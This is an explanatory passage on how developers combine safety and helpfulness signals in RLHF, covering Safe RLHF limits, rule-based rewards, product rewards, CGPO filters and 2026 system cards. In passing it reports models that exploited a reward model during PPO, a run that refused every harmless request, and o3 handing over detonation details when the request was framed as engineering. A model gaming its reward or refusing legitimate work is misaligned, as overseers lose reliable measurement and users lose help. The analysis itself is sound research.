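The best defense of these methods is that a limit on a measured score can be checked. Anyone with the cost model and a sample of prompts can test whether a language model meets its limit, and can repeat the test after every update. A fixed penalty provides no such limit to test against. HC-RLHF makes the most of this advantage because the limit, the confidence level and the assumptions are stated in advance, and the algorithm can end without returning a model. Chittepu and colleagues point out that Safe RLHF offers no reliable way to know beforehand whether a given limit or amount of data will produce a safe model.

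The reply is right about the score, and a failed check is useful even if the score is imperfect, as long as the score has some relation to harm. A passed check is weaker evidence, because training has selected answers that pass. However, the cost model does not have to be used for both training and checking. The same kind of test works with human judgements instead of learned costs, and then it does not matter what zero means or whether training has exploited the cost model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking trained models with human judgements not used in training, as well as with adversarial prompts and safety tests.

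A developer can check a chance constraint on harmful answers by having people judge a random sample. If they judge 299 answers and find none harmful, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers to prompts of the same kind are harmful. This result would depend on the annotators' judgement and the choice of prompts, but it would not require a learned cost or assume a normal distribution.

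A stricter standard is hard to verify. Showing in the same way that fewer than one answer in 100,000 is harmful would take about 300,000 judged answers, none of them harmful. Developers would have to use a learned model for most of the scoring, and its errors would be far more common than the harm they wanted to measure.

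## How developers combine safety and helpfulness signals

A developer that scores helpfulness and safety separately must combine the two scores into one training signal. Safe RLHF does this with a limit on average cost and an adaptive λ. Meta's and OpenAI's published recipes use simpler rules, which switch between the scores, add them with fixed weights, multiply them, or reject answers that fail a check. None of these simpler rules limits the average amount of harm. The training sections of OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards for their newest models do not give the rule for combining the scores.

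### Switching between two reward models

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes one reward model for safety, $R_s$, and another for helpfulness, $R_h$, both with scores between 0 and 1. For each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, PPO used only one of them:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as risky or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15,\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta had tagged the prompts that might lead to unsafe answers, and the threshold of 0.15 was meant to catch unsafe answers to the other prompts. Meta then applied a logit function, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, to the scores, standardised them and subtracted a KL penalty with a fixed weight of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

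With a switching rule, developers don't have to decide how much helpfulness a unit of safety is worth. But on a tagged prompt, only safety affects the reward, so a curt refusal earns as much as an informative answer that is equally safe. On an untagged prompt, safety has no effect until its score falls below 0.15, and then the reward drops suddenly. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 has a logit of 2.2 if its safety is 0.16, but −1.8 if its safety is 0.14. The rule can even favour the wrong answer, because an answer with a safety of 0.14 scores 0.14, while a harmless but useless one with a helpfulness of 0.05 scores only 0.05.

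On Meta's safety test set, the threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so 11% of the answers it flagged were safe and it missed 45% of the unsafe ones. If recall were the same on untagged prompts, almost half of the unsafe answers to those prompts would be scored on helpfulness alone during training.

### Fixed weights fitted to examples

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, added safety terms to a helpfulness score instead. The team worked at OpenAI and included Joshua Achiam, who had developed CPO. In their method, a language model grades each answer on simple statements, such as whether it apologises, criticises the user or complies with the request. The total reward is

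$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_h(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $\phi_i$ is usually the probability that statement $i$ is true. There are between 18 and 23 such features, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with empathy.

The program fits the weights $w_i$ before reinforcement learning starts. For each prompt, a language model writes four answers of known quality. If the right response is a refusal, these are one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The fitting procedure penalises each pair of answers unless the better one scores at least 1 more than the worse one. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop.

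Suppose the helpfulness model scores a refusal at 1 and a forbidden answer at 3. A weight of −3 on forbidden content lowers the forbidden answer's score to 0, which produces the required margin. If the language model later produces a forbidden answer with a helpfulness score of 6, that answer's total is 3, which beats the refusal's 1. An adaptive λ would rise as such answers pushed the cost over its limit, but a fitted weight stays the same until someone refits it.

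Human evaluators compared three models:

| Training | No forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels added | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based model was slightly less safe than the one trained on human labels but refused far fewer harmless requests. Mu and colleagues prefer it because of its F1 score, which weights safety and avoiding needless refusals equally. A developer more worried about forbidden content could reasonably choose the model trained on human labels.

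The balance between safety and helpfulness also depends on the mix of training prompts. When the researchers increased the share of prompts that the model should refuse, it became safer but refused more harmless requests. In an early run with human labels, the model refused every harmless request in the evaluation set because the data contained too few examples of refusals marked as bad.

Mu and colleagues chose this approach mainly because rules are easier to control and update than human preference data. In one experiment, some annotators had favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. Correcting such mistakes often requires new labels, whereas the rule-based method needed only 518 answers labelled by the researchers. However, the method requires a good grader. The largest grading model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time,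 and the smallest only 43.8%.

### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI used a different rule for GPT-5. Its earlier approach taught models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, and Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the problem with this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. One of those earlier models, o3, gave full technical details for remotely setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly reworded request for the same information.

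The new training scores the answer instead. The safety score $s$ is 1 if the answer fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates the policy, and somewhere in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score $h$ also lies between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The reward is high only when the safety and helpfulness scores are both high. If the helpfulness score $h$ measured only whether the model did what the user asked, a refusal and a set of dangerous instructions would both receive zero reward, so training would not favor the refusal. OpenAI's helpfulness score therefore also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal and a safe alternative.

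Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the safety policy. Their reward multiplies a safety score $s$ by a helpfulness score $h$, so it strictly penalises only violations with $s = 0$. An answer with $s = 0.9$ and $h = 1$ receives a reward of 0.9, more than a fully compliant answer with $h = 0.8$.

In the fast/slow problem, if the fast action's safety score is 0, its product is also 0, so the agent always acts slowly. This is correct if no single decision may exceed the limit. If the safety score is 0.25, the fast action's product is 0.25, which is more than the slow action's 0.2, so the agent always acts fast. Under a limit on average cost, the best policy is to act fast one time in four, but no safety score makes the agent prefer that mix.

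The researchers tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts, with four answers to each. They compared o3 with GPT-5, and two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The new training made models safer on dual-use prompts, which could have legitimate or harmful purposes, and left safety on openly malicious prompts about the same. It also made the models more helpful and their remaining failures less severe.

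These results support the training method as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores, because the new method also changed the supervised examples. Those examples taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer and a refusal with alternatives. The helpfulness average includes only answers that the grader rated safe, so each model's average covers a different set of answers. OpenAI also kept one rule that depends on the prompt, which is that the model should decline if a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

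### Rejecting answers that fail a check

In *The Perfect Blend* (2024), Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta tested Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which uses a set of "judges" to check every answer during training. Some judges are ordinary programs that run code, compare a mathematical answer with the correct one or count paragraphs. Others are language models that look for safety violations, factual errors or needless refusals. An answer passes only if it satisfies every judge assigned to that kind of task.

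In one version of CGPO, an answer that fails earns 0. An answer that passes earns

$$\sigma\big(R(x,y) - R(x,\bar y)\big),$$

which is the predicted probability that people would prefer it to a stored answer $\bar y$ to the same prompt. The filter depends on this conversion. A reward model trained on comparisons can give a good answer a negative score, in which case a failed answer with a score of 0 would beat it. The converted score is always positive, so every answer that passes beats every answer that fails.

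This objective is the strict requirement that Dai and colleagues started with before replacing it with a limit on average harm. It needs no multiplier because prompts do not share a harm budget, so the best policy gives each prompt its best passing answer. Xu and colleagues proved that the loss of reward and the probability of a failed answer both shrink towards zero during training if the best policy never fails, under some further mild assumptions. The theorem therefore covers how often answers fail, which Safe RLHF does not directly control, but failure is still defined by the judges' verdicts.

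The researchers trained Llama 3.0 70B for 600 updates with each of three versions of CGPO, which used the same judges but treated failed answers differently. They then used a separate classifier to measure violations on adversarial prompts and another to measure refusals of harmless ones.

| Training | Safety violations | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3% | 16% |
| PPO with one reward model | 3% | 12% |
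| CGPO, failed answers earn 0 | 5% | 4% |
| CGPO, imitate the best passing answer | 2% | 12% |
| CGPO, DPO on passing and failing answers | 1% | 24% |

The version covered by the theorem had the most violations, more than the model it started from. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to long training and to the judges' own verdicts on the training prompts, but it shows that the theorem guarantees little about a model after 600 updates. The three versions also reached very different balances between violations and refusals, and without a limit to set, the developer could not choose one in advance.

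The filter's clearest success was in programming. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, PPO lowered the success rate without worked examples from 15% to 0.6%, because the model had learned to exploit the reward model. The first version of CGPO raised the rate to 76%. Without the judges, CGPO's coding scores also fell after about 180 updates. Unit tests check directly whether a program works, whereas the safety judge is another learned model that makes its own errors.

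CGPO combines its filter with two other rules. It uses a safety reward model for prompts with harmful intent and a helpfulness reward model for most others. It then adds up the updates from the different tasks, using weights fixed in advance.

Xu and colleagues say they left an adaptive multiplier out of CGPO to make the algorithm simpler and easier to use on large models. They also object to using the same weights for every prompt, since a weighting of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness might work well in ordinary conversation but lead to risky answers in dangerous situations. That objection also applies to Safe RLHF, which uses one λ for all prompts. However, they compared CGPO only with PPO and DPO, so their results do not show that a filter works better than an adaptive λ.

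### One pair of answers under each rule

Suppose a user asks what methods car thieves use. One answer goes into practical detail and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety. Another gives a broad overview and scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Let the cost be 1 minus the safety score, and let the filter reject any answer with a safety score below 0.5.

| Rule | Detailed answer | Overview | Preferred |
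|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, untagged prompt | 0.90 | 0.40 | detailed |
| Switching, tagged prompt | 0.40 | 1.00 | overview |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.40 | overview |
| Filter | 0 | 0.40 | overview |
| Lagrangian, λ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | detailed |
| Lagrangian, λ = 2 | −0.30 | 0.40 | overview |

A fixed-weight sum of the helpfulness and safety signals gives the same scores as the Lagrangian when its multiplier, λ, equals that weight. The two answers tie when λ is about 0.83.

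With an adaptive λ, the choice between these answers depends on how the model behaves on other prompts. If its answers to those prompts become safer, the average cost falls below the limit and λ decreases. Once λ drops below 0.83, training starts to favour the detailed answer. The other rules rank the two answers the same way regardless of the model's behaviour on other prompts, which is an advantage for a developer whose policy is never to allow a certain kind of answer.

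The disadvantage is that these rules set no target for the overall level of harm. With a Lagrangian, the developer can lower the limit on harm and let training adjust the weight, whereas with a product the developer has to change the policy or the grader, retrain the model and measure the result.

The rules also respond differently to changes in the scores. Doubling every helpfulness score leaves the product's ranking unchanged but raises the λ at which the two answers tie under the Lagrangian to 1.67. Subtracting 0.2 from both helpfulness scores doesn't affect the Lagrangian's ranking, but it changes the products to 0.28 and 0.20, so the detailed answer wins. A product therefore needs a helpfulness score with a meaningful zero, which a reward model trained only on comparisons does not provide. Grading errors can also change the product's ranking. If the detailed answer's safety score were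 0.45 instead of 0.40, its product would be 0.405 and it would narrowly win.

### Multipliers that have nothing to do with harm

Developers also use Lagrange multipliers for other purposes in language-model training. Moskovitz and colleagues, for example, use them to enforce limits on text-quality scores. They developed a version that searches for the right limits during a single training run, which avoids preliminary experiments.

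Some versions of PPO adjust β, the weight on the KL penalty, to keep the average divergence from the reference model near a target chosen by the designer. The program raises β when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it when below. This is a Lagrangian method in which the cost is divergence instead of harm.

For example, suppose that the reference policy in the fast/slow problem chooses each action half the time and that the target divergence is 0.13. Without the cost limit, β settles at about 0.73, and the agent acts fast three quarters of the time. If someone multiplied all the rewards by ten, β would rise to about 7.3 and the policy would stay the same. If β were instead fixed at 0.73, the agent would act fast almost every time after this change. With an adaptive β, the designer therefore doesn't have to find a new weight whenever the scale of the reward changes.

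If β settles, the target holds only as an average over the training prompts, like a limit on expected cost. However, the target does not limit harm. In the example, a policy that acts fast a quarter of the time is as far from the reference policy as one that acts fast three quarters of the time, but has a third of the cost.

CGPO's first version restricts divergence for each answer, without a multiplier. It multiplies the reward by

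$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big),$$

where $K$ is the cap. With $K = 10$, an answer loses half its reward when it has become about 150 times as likely as under the reference model, and all of it at about 22,000 times. Xu and colleagues say that this strictly bounds the divergence. It does remove the incentive to go past the cap, but a large update could still carry the model beyond it.

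Limits on answer length can work in a similar way. One of CGPO's judges passes or fails answers on more than 30 kinds of precise instruction, including requests for a certain length or number of paragraphs. On IFEval, a test with 541 such prompts, the starting model's average accuracy was 75%. Two versions of CGPO raised it to 83%, but the third lowered it to 70%, while PPO reached 81% without the judge. Training with an exact check therefore does not ensure that the finished model will meet the requirement.

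### What the 2026 system cards disclose

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning and that reasoning helps it follow safety policies, but gives no reward formula. Another passage mentions improvements to "our grading during reinforcement learning" but does not specify what changed.

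OpenAI still measures the share of "safe completions", meaning answers and actions that its policies do not forbid. This fits the approach introduced with GPT-5, but a test metric cannot show whether the reward is still the product of safety and helpfulness scores. The card also reports that Astra is better than earlier models at both handling harmful requests safely and helping with legitimate ones, though any of the rules discussed here could produce that result.

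OpenAI trained Astra so that its refusal boundary can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk, which resembles an adjustable limit. A single λ would normally produce the same balance for every user, though a model could also learn to respond to different values of λ, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' agents did. The card's overview does not explain how OpenAI trained Astra to adjust its refusal boundary.

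Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models says that training after the initial phase aimed to align the model with the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Paid workers contributed preference judgements, safety evaluations and adversarial tests. The card's description of training does not explain how the resulting signals were combined. In tests, the model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

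The companies may use constrained methods even though these descriptions give no formula. Either company could be using an adaptive multiplier, a product of the two signals, or an unpublished method. Outsiders also cannot check whether a model met its training limit if they do not know whether it had one.

Developers can also adjust the balance after training. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Everyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Because the previous version was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic set a wider safety margin for the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and accepted that they would also block some harmless uses.

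Like a robot's safety layer, these classifiers act while the system is in use. They can also differ between groups of users, which would be difficult with a single limit on average cost. OpenAI has similar safeguards but runs its main safety evaluations without them, so those results apply only to the trained model, not the whole system people use.
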